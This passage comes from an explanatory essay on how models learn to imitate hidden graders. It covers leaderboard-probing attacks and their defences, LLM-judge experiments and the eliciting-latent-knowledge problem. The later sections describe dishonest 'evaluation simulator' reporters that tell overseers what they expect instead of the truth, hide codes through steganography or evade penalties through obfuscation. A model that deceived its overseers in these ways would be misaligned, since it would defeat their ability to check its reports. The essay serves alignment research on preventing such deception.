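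Reporting scores less precisely also makes the attack harder. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, and the scores of two random lists of 4,000 answers typically differ by about one percentage point, so participants could see all the differences the attack relies on. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would hide most of them. But a participant could still look for a submission whose score is so close to a rounding boundary that changing one answer can change the published score. The Ladder prevents much of this by not publishing small improvements.

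Adding random noise makes each score less informative but doesn't stop the leak. If the organiser added noise with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels would need about fifteen times as many submissions for the same gain. Honest participants would no longer be able to see improvements of one or two points. The noise must stay the same when somebody resubmits the same answers, or they can average it away.

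The secret-key grader can change its key with almost no effort, and an imitator must then start learning the new key from scratch. If the key is 128 bits long and the grader changes it after every 100 verdicts, about 270 million wrong keys still fit those verdicts at the time of the change, and they split almost evenly over what the next verdict would be. Even an imitator with unlimited computing power could then do little better than guess. A 128-bit key is therefore an information-theoretic barrier for its first hundred or so verdicts, as long as the function's outputs look like independent coin flips from one key to the next.

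New test questions take work to write and answer, but they may be the only remedy when the secret has leaked by another route. Submission limits, rounding and noise can't protect a test whose answers are already in the model's weights. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which are trained only to continue text. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

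## Can experiments tell missing information from missing computation?

The surest way to find out why an imitator keeps mispredicting a grader is to look at how the grader gets its hidden data. When that isn't possible, for instance because the grader is a group of people who can't fully explain their standards, the developer has only the imitator's errors to go on. A drop in those errors can show that part of the barrier was computational, but a lack of progress can't show that information is missing.

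### Falling and flat curves

Suppose we give an imitator more and more computing power while its data stays the same, and measure its log loss on new cases. The loss can never drop below H(V | X), which depends only on the data. If the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.6 bits per verdict, at least 0.3 bits of the original loss came from unfinished computation, because the data needed to avoid it was already there. Missing information accounts for between zero and 0.6 bits per verdict.

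The curves for the coin grader and the secret-key grader would both stay flat at 1 bit, even though almost no information about the secret-key grader is missing after 200 verdicts. Studying the log more closely wouldn't show whether information or computation is missing, because no efficient test can distinguish the two graders' verdicts on new responses.

A developer who can submit the same response twice can also check whether the verdicts agree. The coin grader's verdicts would differ half the time, and the secret-key grader's never would. Two verdicts on the same response differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so if the grader draws its hidden data afresh each time, the lowest possible squared error is half the rate of disagreement. The test can mislead in both directions, though. The chemistry teacher would give the same report the same mark twice because the figure in the notebook hasn't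 changed, even though the classmate can't see that figure. And a keyed grader that fed its function a running count along with each response would give different verdicts half the time, although the key fixed every verdict.

### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities that take the observer's computing power into account. Let Y be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can work out the probability of any possible dataset within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

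|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the patterns that an observer with this much time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. In a conditional version, the program reads the responses and predicts only the verdicts.

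A log of a million coin flips has an epiplexity close to zero and a time-bounded entropy of a million bits. A log that alternates between accept and reject has very little of either. A million verdicts from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed have an ordinary entropy of at most 128 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time programs, the time-bounded entropy of such outputs is nearly as large as their length and their epiplexity is nearly constant, so both measures are about the same for this log as for coin flips.

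This result depends on the seed being random. If the seed were fixed, a short program with the seed built in would predict every verdict, and that program would count under the definition even if nobody could find it. A developer who estimates these quantities by training a network may therefore get a time-bounded entropy far above the true value.

The simplest way to estimate epiplexity uses the loss curve from training. Each time the network meets a new example, we record its loss before it learns from that example, and subtract the loss that the finished network would have had on it. The sum of these differences is the area between the loss curve and its final level, and it estimates the epiplexity. The final loss, multiplied by the number of cases, estimates the time-bounded entropy. Suppose an imitator's loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.4 bits over 10,000 verdicts and then stays there.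 The area is ½ × 10,000 × 0.6 = 3,000 bits, so the imitator has learned about 3,000 bits of pattern. The remaining loss of 0.4 bits per verdict may come from missing information, computation that the imitator can't do, or both.

(This method is only a heuristic. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter one, in which a second network learns from examples that the first one generates. It takes two to ten times as long. The simple method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.)

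Their experiments with cellular automata show that a flat loss curve can mislead. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step all the cells update at once, and a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The first row completely determines the last, so no information is missing. Under Rule 15, a simple rule, the loss fell quickly and levelled off. Under Rule 54 it kept falling slowly as training went on. Under Rule 30 it didn't fall at all, and the models predicted the final row no better than chance. Yet applying Rule 30 directly takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which a laptop does almost instantly. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence even of a large computational barrier. It may only mean that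 this kind of network, trained in this way, doesn't find the method.

Another experiment combined both barriers. Researchers hid the first h cells of a 32-cell starting row and trained models to predict the row after only four steps of Rule 30. The loss eventually settled at h bits for the whole final row, exactly the amount of information hidden, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying all 2ʰ possible values for the hidden cells and discarding those that don't match the part of the final row already seen. A developer who stopped training early would have attributed much of the loss to missing information when more computation could have removed it.

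Extrapolating from a smooth curve is also unsafe. In another experiment with Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out intermediate rows. The second model did worse until it had a certain amount of computing, then suddenly did better, probably because it could now carry out the rule step by step.

### Four interventions

In experiments on graders, the developer usually makes one of four changes: giving the imitator the hidden data, letting it compute for longer, showing it more labelled verdicts, or replacing it with a stronger model. The table shows how each change would affect the three graders from earlier and a teacher who fails every report written in pencil but has never told anyone about this rule.

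| Change | Coin | Answer key | Secret key, after 200 verdicts | Pencil rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it the hidden data | Errors vanish | Errors vanish | Errors vanish | Errors vanish |
| More computing time | No effect | Helps once it can factor N | Helps once it can search the keys | No effect |
| More labelled verdicts | No effect | No effect | No effect | Errors soon vanish |
| A stronger model | No effect | Helps if it finds a faster way to factor | Helps if it finds a weakness in the function | Helps if it guesses the rule |

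(More verdicts don't help against the answer-key grader because anyone can multiply two primes and label the result without asking the grader.)

Real graders fit several of these columns at once, and an experimenter who sees no effect can't know whether a little more computation would have produced one. Even so, the pattern across all four rows is more informative than any single row.

### Giving the judge the hidden data

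Giving the imitator the hidden data helps it imitate every grader in the table, so an improvement shows that the data matters but not whether the imitator could have worked it out on its own. For example, language-model judges (models that grade other models' answers) gained about as much in one study as in another, but for different reasons.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges could tell whether answers to reasoning questions were right, with and without the reference answer. Half of the 2,000 answers were right. Removing the reference lowered most judges' accuracy by between 5 and 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8 to 78.9 per cent. More than half of the answers were to mathematics questions, and a well-posed mathematics question determines its own answer. A judge with unlimited computation could derive the reference answers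 to such questions, so the references help only by saving computation.

In the other study, the judges did lack information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept each judge and its instructions the same and varied only the information it was given. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When also given the passages, it found that one of them gave a price per square foot. No amount of thought about the reply could have revealed the error, because the same reply would have been correct if none of the passages had given a price.

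Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on 1,100 claims, each paired with a source document that either supported it or didn't. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the three judges | 0.565 | 0.775 |
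| Highest of the three judges | 0.587 | 0.795 |

The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest, but the weakest judge with the document easily beat the strongest without it. Kumar and colleagues point out that three similar scores don't establish a limit on what a judge can do without the source. A model that had already learned the relevant facts could do better on many claims. The argument about the house, which doesn't depend on the scores, is the stronger reason to think that information is missing.

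An experiment on models now several generations old suggests how the two barriers can mix. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2024) gave judges extra guidelines for RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts on which a judge has to pick the response that people preferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 88.1 to 94.4 per cent. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 82.1 to 88.0 per cent, about as much as replacing it with Pro would have raised the score without the guidelines.

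The two remedies helped in different categories, however. Flash with guidelines beat Pro without them on ordinary chat and safety, while Pro did better on reasoning and harder chat questions. For ordinary chat and safety, Zhou and colleagues used a model to distil the guidelines from responses that already had ratings. For the other categories, they wrote one guideline by hand. One explanation is that the distilled guidelines supplied information about what raters like, which a larger model can't deduce, whereas performance on reasoning questions depends mostly on computing power. Because the distilled guidelines came from rated responses, part of this experiment tested the effect of adding labelled verdicts.

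### When the judge doesn't use what it gets

A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. More information never raises the error of an ideal predictor, because it can ignore what doesn't help, but it can confuse a real judge. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. Giving it the original article raised its balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769. Adding a good summary written by a person lowered it to 0.618, because the judge started to reject correct sentences whose content was missing from that summary. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped more than the background text did.

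An experiment of this kind also needs a control with irrelevant material. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the sources for a different question, it found 76 per cent of the marked errors, compared with 61 per cent when it had no sources. The judge found more because it flagged errors more readily, not because the wrong sources contained useful information, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right sources, it found 92 per cent of the errors and raised only 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

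A judge may even disregard the hidden data when given it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had thirteen models grade by the reference provided. For each question, the models saw one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 per cent with the correct references to 49.8 per cent when the replacements were random answers of the same type. It often marked answers wrong that matched the reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer, so the judges could follow the instructions but tended to rely more on what they had learned than on the reference.

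Better prompts helped little, and larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones, but some newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost less than three points on each of the four datasets. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6 to 49.3 per cent on SciQ, but a version that reasons before it answers fell only from 99.0 to 85.2. The reference determined every verdict by design, yet someone who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that it contained little information about the verdict.

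### Giving the judge more time

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more computation at the time of judgement can replace a person's list of criteria. The study used 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. Experts wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the responses. Judges then compared the responses using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the expert's rubric.

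| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Each of seven judges was 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with its own. Extra computation didn't reduce this gap. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per task instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 per cent however many rubrics it wrote, and repeated revision moved it from 58.0 to 58.6 and then to 58.2. It reached 75.4 per cent with two items from a human rubric and 85.3 per cent with eight.

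One task is to write code that converts any SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB, "to handle all the cases". The expert's rubric requires the response to admit that this is unrealistic and to say which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires particular software libraries but has no criterion about whether the request is realistic, so the judge prefers a response that falsely claims to handle everything.

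These results don't prove that the models lack information. The experts wrote their rubrics from the task alone, so whatever they added came from general knowledge and a sense of what matters to people, and a large language model was trained on a great deal of text about both. Writing 32 rubrics instead of 4 is also only one way to use more computing power, and it won't help if the model overlooks the same point every time.

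Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored so far below 50 per cent that reversing each of its choices would have given 61.2 per cent, higher than its score with its own rubrics. The responses therefore contained usable information about the preferences, but the judge interpreted it wrongly. It needed to learn which features were misleading, and examples of human preferences could teach it that.

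### Adding labelled verdicts

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Support Vector Rubrics* with 36,591 pairs of responses, each with one preferred and one rejected.

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the other. Similar suggestions are merged into a shared bank of about a thousand.
2. A small network learns which criteria suit which kind of task, and each criterion gets a weight according to how well it predicts the preferences.
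3. The system finds the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. A language model writes new, slightly flawed responses to those tasks, and the system looks for criteria that expose the flaws.
4. After three rounds, the bank is frozen. For a new task, the network picks six criteria without seeing the responses, and a judge applies them.

GPT-OSS-120B, acting as the judge, scored 59.0 per cent on RubricBench with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1 per cent with human-written ones. With the learned rubrics it scored 82.8 per cent, which reduced the gap from 24.1 points to 0.3. The same frozen rubric bank worked nearly as well with four other judges. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, reached only 60.3 per cent with rubrics it wrote itself.

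Human rubrics helped, more computation didn't, and labelled verdicts helped almost as much as the rubrics. This matches the pencil rule in the table of four graders. The raters' preferences behave like a fixed secret without cryptographic protection. Someone who sees only a task can't be sure of them, but they're similar enough across tasks that past verdicts reveal them. Whether the original gap counts as informational therefore depends on whether the imitator's data includes those verdicts.

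When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3 per cent, the largest drop from any change they tried to the method. The models could apparently put sensible criteria into words, and much of what the labels added was how heavily each one should count.

Alternatively, the labels may have given the judge no new information about people and only prompted it to use what it already had. A model might have learned that people dislike padding and still fail to consider it when writing a rubric. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to draw out that information without labels. If this also closed the gap, the judge had the information from the start, but if it failed, the experimenter would again have a flat curve.

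Equal accuracy also does not mean that the learned rubrics recovered what the experts knew. Judgements based on the two kinds of rubric disagreed on 26.8 per cent of the pairs.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 798 |
| Only the learned rubrics right | 152 |
| Only the human rubrics right | 155 |
| Both wrong | 42 |

If the two sets of errors were independent, we'd expect them to overlap on about 33 pairs, not far from the actual 42. The learned rubrics reached the same score in a different way. To find out whether an imitator reproduces a particular grader, a developer would need to compare their verdicts case by case.

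The training data also came from HelpSteer3, which RubricBench draws on. Sun and colleagues removed examples whose wording overlapped with the test, but any habits that the same group of raters showed throughout would remain. On three broader benchmarks, the same judge averaged 87.2 per cent with the learned rubrics and 87.0 without any rubric, so the large gain on RubricBench seems to depend on the kind of difficult pair it selects.

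The learned rubrics fell furthest short of the human ones on safety, where they scored 83.8 per cent compared with 92.5. RubricBench has only about 80 safety pairs, so the gap is seven pairs. But on the safety questions of two other benchmarks, the judge scored about 9 and 11 points lower with the learned rubrics than with no rubric. The training examples covered general requests, code, several languages and science, with no separate safety category. If the raters' views on when to refuse a request don't follow from their views on good code, tens of thousands of verdicts about code would not reveal their views on refusal.

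### Using a stronger model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the grading rule is hidden. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people.

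If the games had given no way to learn the rules, a stronger model wouldn't have helped. But the people in the tests had the same screen and controls, and they worked out the rules by trying things, much as the agent in front of the tiger's door could have learned by listening. The games therefore supplied enough information for somebody with ordinary human knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard test software and 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The flat scores in March did not reflect an information-theoretic barrier.

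It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. A newer model usually has more training data as well as more computing power, so replacing the model changes both. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this affected its two earlier tests. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours in its reasoning without being told the code, so it had evidently seen similar puzzles before. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation tried to make the games unlike one another and unlike existing video games, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The adapted software is another change, and accounts for the last 30 points.

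Theoretical physics provides a cleaner case, because a well-defined calculation has only one right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were numbers that nobody could guess or look up. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem, and 46 when it couldn't. The answer key was hidden, but the problems determined the answers, so the barrier was computational, and the model overcame it on nearly all of them.

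No model solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues explain that whoever sets such a problem starts from the equation and so knows something the solver doesn't. The problem's wording also relied on a play on terms. After the tests, they discovered that they hadn't fully specified the conventions for two other problems, such as how to define a quantity, so more than one answer was reasonable. They accepted each of the choices the models had made.

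### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. According to the corrected solutions, Astra's answer was right in every case.

Before the corrections, solving the problems and predicting the grader were two different tasks, because a problem determines its true answer but not which slip an expert will make in solving it. Suppose an exam has 50 questions and the key is wrong on five of them at random. A student who answers everything correctly scores 45. To predict the marks, the student would have to know which five entries are wrong, and skill in physics wouldn't help with that. If the key has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, even a perfect solver faces 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the verdict on each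 correct answer. These errors hardly matter for a weaker student, whose uncertainty comes mostly from the difficulty of the problems. As models improve, that part shrinks and the errors in the key make up more of what is left.

(Some mistakes do have a pattern. An imitator that had seen many of one expert's solutions might learn that this expert often drops a factor of two, and could then predict some of the wrong entries.)

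A student who scores 50 out of 50 on that exam has therefore probably seen the key. Developers can use this to distinguish skill from leaked answers, by comparing a model's answers with key entries they later find to be wrong or with wrong entries they plant on purpose. A model that works out the correct answers will disagree with the key on those questions, while one that has memorised the key or learned to imitate it will repeat its mistakes. The method works best with answers that are hard to reach by accident, such as long numbers, because otherwise a solver and an expert may make the same error. Shared errors also make a strong model less useful for cleaning up a key, since rechecking only the questions on which the model and the key disagree will miss any errors they share.

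The judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment faced the same choice between the truth and the answer key. GPT-4o scored badly because it rejected false reference answers, so it failed to imitate a grader that follows its key. If those references had been honest mistakes in a physics exam, its verdicts would often have been correct.

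## Can the cost of imitation make honest answers easier to learn?

If a model sees everything its evaluators see, it has the information it needs to act as an evaluation simulator and answer with what they would conclude. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make this imitation harder than answering honestly.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of locks and traps. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

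If a thief puts a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of a camera, the footage still seems to show the diamond. A model that reliably predicts this footage has to represent the screen somewhere in its calculations, but people watching the footage can't tell the screen is there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. A direct translator would answer all of these correctly by finding where the predictor represents the diamond and reporting what it finds. An evaluation simulator would also answer them correctly, by working out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage. If a thief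 puts up a screen good enough to fool a person, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the evaluation simulator would answer that it is safe.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* writes an idealised person's answer as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

where q is the question, ω is what the person observes, and O(s) is what they would observe if the world were in state s. The person works out how likely each state is, given the observations, and reads the answer off those probabilities. The reporter has q and ω too. The person's way of reasoning stays the same from one question to the next, so the training answers gradually reveal it, as verdicts reveal a fixed secret. Only the cost of the calculation could then keep the reporter from imitating the person.

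Imitation starts with some advantages over honest answering. If people make mistakes in the training answers, an evaluation simulator scores better because it reproduces them. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that a model which already predicts people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but may have to build new machinery to put its own calculations into words.

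### Charging for size and time

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works whatever goes on inside the model, so they examine each proposal as a game. A builder describes a method, and a breaker looks for a possible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single coherent counterexample defeats the method, however unlikely. The counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but they don't show that it usually would.

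In their standard test case, the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on others. The person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond.

One proposal is to penalise the reporter's size, because an evaluation simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. But these definitions may get longer as the predictor grows, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the person's model. If the predictor describes the room in terms of atoms or fields, defining "diamond" could eventually take more space than the person's whole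 model.

Penalising computing time has a similar problem. Suppose that simulating a person takes a billion steps, and that direct translation takes one step for every thousand variables in the predictor. If the predictor has a billion variables, translation takes a million steps and the penalty favours honesty. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, translation takes ten billion steps and the penalty favours the simulator.

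The amount of computation the simulator needs stays fixed only if the person's reasoning is fairly easy to reproduce. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message that appears in the footage. But the predictor may not be able to read the message either, in which case neither reporter can answer questions about it. Developers need questions that the direct translator can answer with little computation by reusing the predictor's work, but that the simulator can answer only by hard inference. The predictor's work would then serve the same purpose as the secret factors of N in the answer-key grader. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might find such questions, and thought this counterexample left much more hope than their earlier ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited others to try, also left this possibility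 open.

Developers could also penalize the reporter for all the computation behind every value it reads. The penalty should be lower for a direct translator, which can stop once the predictor has computed the theft, than for a simulator, which needs the predicted footage that the predictor computes last. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, it has enough information to determine what people will believe, but it has not yet computed whether the theft will happen. The reporter with the lowest penalty stops there and says that the diamond is safe.

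A direct translator also depends on details of one particular predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal. An evaluation simulator works with any predictor that stores its footage in the same place, so developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it doesn't. The check takes little space if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms obeying a few laws would.

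Christiano and colleagues' last proposal compares answers across cases. Suppose two attempted thefts are nearly identical, but the screen is visible in only one. A simulator would look suspicious if it reported tampering only where people could see it. To avoid suspicion, it would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible cases, which might be harder than telling the truth. The breaker argues that some false story probably passes every check people can make, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. The work needed to find that story also might not grow as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive, so combining consistency checks with a time penalty seems the most promising of these ideas.

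### Making imitation waste effort

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, ran a contest for new proposals. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win without solving the problem if defeating it required a new counterexample.

Some entrants suggested starting with a predictor so simple that translating it directly is easier than simulating a person. Developers would then enlarge the predictor in small steps and penalise changes to the reporter, hoping that updating an honest reporter would always require a smaller change than replacing it. This could fail if the predictor begins to use a second, quite different method of prediction. A direct translator would need a whole new part for that method, and an evaluation simulator might be a smaller addition.

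*ELK Proposal* tries to make simulating the evaluator waste time that the predictor needs. The predictor must do part of its thinking inside a fixed copy of a person's reasoning. An encoder turns the predictor's state into beliefs for the copy, the copy reasons for a while, and a decoder converts the result into a form the predictor can use. If the encoder only gives the copy the beliefs a person would form from the finished footage, the copy's reasoning adds nothing and the predictions get worse. If the encoder describes the situation honestly, the copy's reasoning can contribute to the predictions.

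Evan Hubinger found a dishonest encoder that would also be useful. It shows the copy what imaginary extra cameras would record. In training, this helps about as much as an honest description, but some tampering would fool the imaginary cameras too. The post also credits Leo Gao with pointing out that translation probably gets harder as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not. The easiest option may then be to insert the expected answers and use the rest of the copy as storage.

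### Rewarding answers that are hard to predict

Suppose the footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has stolen it and hidden the theft behind a screen. An evaluation simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different ones. Someone with only the footage could therefore predict all of the simulator's answers but not all of the translator's. This suggests rewarding a reporter for answers that are hard to predict from the footage, or that change when the predictor's state changes.

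A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. It randomly picks a world that fits the footage, giving each world the probability that the person would assign to it, and answers as if that world were real. Suppose people who watch certain footage would think the diamond is 70 per cent likely to be safe, but thieves have actually taken it in 5 per cent of such cases. To someone with only the footage, each of this reporter's answers has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.29 bits for the direct translator's, so the reward would favour the dishonest reporter even though its answers don't depend on what actually happened to the diamond.

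The trick resembles the gearbox clerk's forged log, which had the right proportion of rejections, but many were in the wrong places. Training on easy questions doesn't expose the trick, because when people are certain of the answer, there is only one answer to sample.

Other entrants wanted to reward useful information instead of unpredictability. A second AI would try to reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter would get a higher reward if its answers helped. The second AI's limited computing power favors honest answers, which provide information in a form that is easier to use. Answers that scramble the state may contain plenty of information about it, but the second AI may be unable to recover it, just as an efficient observer can't recover the seed of a pseudorandom generator.

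But instead of scrambling the state, a dishonest reporter can hide a simple code in its choice of words, a practice called steganography. Developers could require short, consistent answers, but the reporter could still hide the code in answers about things people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions helps only partly, because wherever tampering is plausible, people can't determine many relevant facts from the footage, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

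Developers might instead try to recognise an evaluation simulator by its contents, since it includes a model of a person that should be easy to adapt to other predictions about people. The Alignment Research Center replies that training could produce an obfuscated simulator, a program that gives the same answers but whose parts nobody can reuse. If direct translation requires enough computation, even the obfuscated simulator would require less, and developers would be unable to detect the dishonest reporter by trying to reuse its parts.

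### What correct feedback leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two limits on training by feedback. The paper uses a causal influence diagram, in which circles represent facts, squares represent an agent's decisions and diamonds represent its rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

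For a given question, let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's best guess and D the agent's answer. The agent receives a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The answer D is honest if it is the value of Y the agent considers most likely. An agent is robustly capable over a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

Let o be what the agent observes. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, under some training condition,

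argmax P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax P(Y = y | o),

where argmax means the answer y with the highest probability. In words, the evaluator's most likely belief differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent sees. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The main step of the proof is short. The expected reward for answering y is P(E = y | o), so the best answer is always the evaluator's most likely belief, even where the truth is probably something else. (The theorem also needs technical conditions, which ensure that a capable agent has an accurate model of its environment.)

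Whether an evaluator's errors are learnable can matter more than how often they occur. An evaluator who gets 30 per cent of cases wrong at random still rewards honesty on average, as the noisy mathematics grader did. A second evaluator might be wrong only when there is a good screen, which always fools them. Even if screens appear in only 1 per cent of cases, this more accurate evaluator rewards dishonesty in those cases, because "safe" earns the reward and "gone" doesn't.

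The definition also uses exact probabilities, however long they would take to calculate. Friedl and colleagues mention that an agent with more computing power may make better use of the same observations, but they assume that every agent uses its model of the world optimally. As an artificial example of what this assumption leaves out, suppose each question came with a six-hundred-digit N and two random numbers with Jacobi symbol +1, and the evaluator got the answer wrong exactly when both were squares modulo N. The inputs determine every mistake, so the mistakes count as learnable. But an efficient agent that didn't know the factors of N would see mistakes that looked random and occurred a quarter of the time, so its best strategy would be to answer honestly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no efficient agent could be robustly capable here.

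A computational barrier could therefore favor honest answers in principle, but people's mistakes are unlikely to depend on hard problems in number theory. People tend to believe a clear picture or a confident explanation, and a capable model can easily learn this tendency.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. During training, the same answers are best whether the agent aims to tell the truth or to agree with the evaluator. A training method that doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another may therefore produce either an evaluation simulator or an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely it is to produce the simulator.

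It also doesn't rule out the penalties on computing time, since a method that favors faster reporters isn't indifferent. The "impossibility" in the title applies to methods that judge an agent only by its answers and are meant to guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. In the vault example, direct translation takes a lot of computation largely because the agent and its developers use different variables, and the theorems don't account for that computation.

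### Telling the model who is grading

Developers could label each judgement in the training data with how good its evaluator is, instead of removing the evaluator's mistakes. They would train the model on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators and then ask for the judgement of a better one. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may simply learn which answers go with each label. A label higher than any in the training data could then produce bad answers, because no real evaluator ever matched it.

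*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of the idea. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, a measure of how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt gave its value. In the test, the label described an evaluator with s = 0. Average accuracy was 73.8 per cent, against 51.5 per cent for models trained without labels and 48.4 per cent for models trained with shuffled labels. The method worked well in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model kept agreeing with the user.

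Honesty earned more reward whenever s was below 1, which covers half of the training range, so the model saw many evaluators who rewarded honest answers and had to extend that pattern only slightly. But in the vault, there may be no evaluator in the series good enough to reward an honest report of the best-hidden thefts.

### Data that only the evaluator has

Giving the evaluator an extra sensor can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the predictor's calculations show that the diamond is gone, while the footage shows it safe. A hidden pressure sensor reveals the theft to the evaluator with probability c; otherwise, the evaluator believes the footage. If the reporter gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with the evaluator and 0 for disagreeing, the average reward is c for "gone" and 1 − c for "safe", so the honest answer gets more reward on average when c is above one half.

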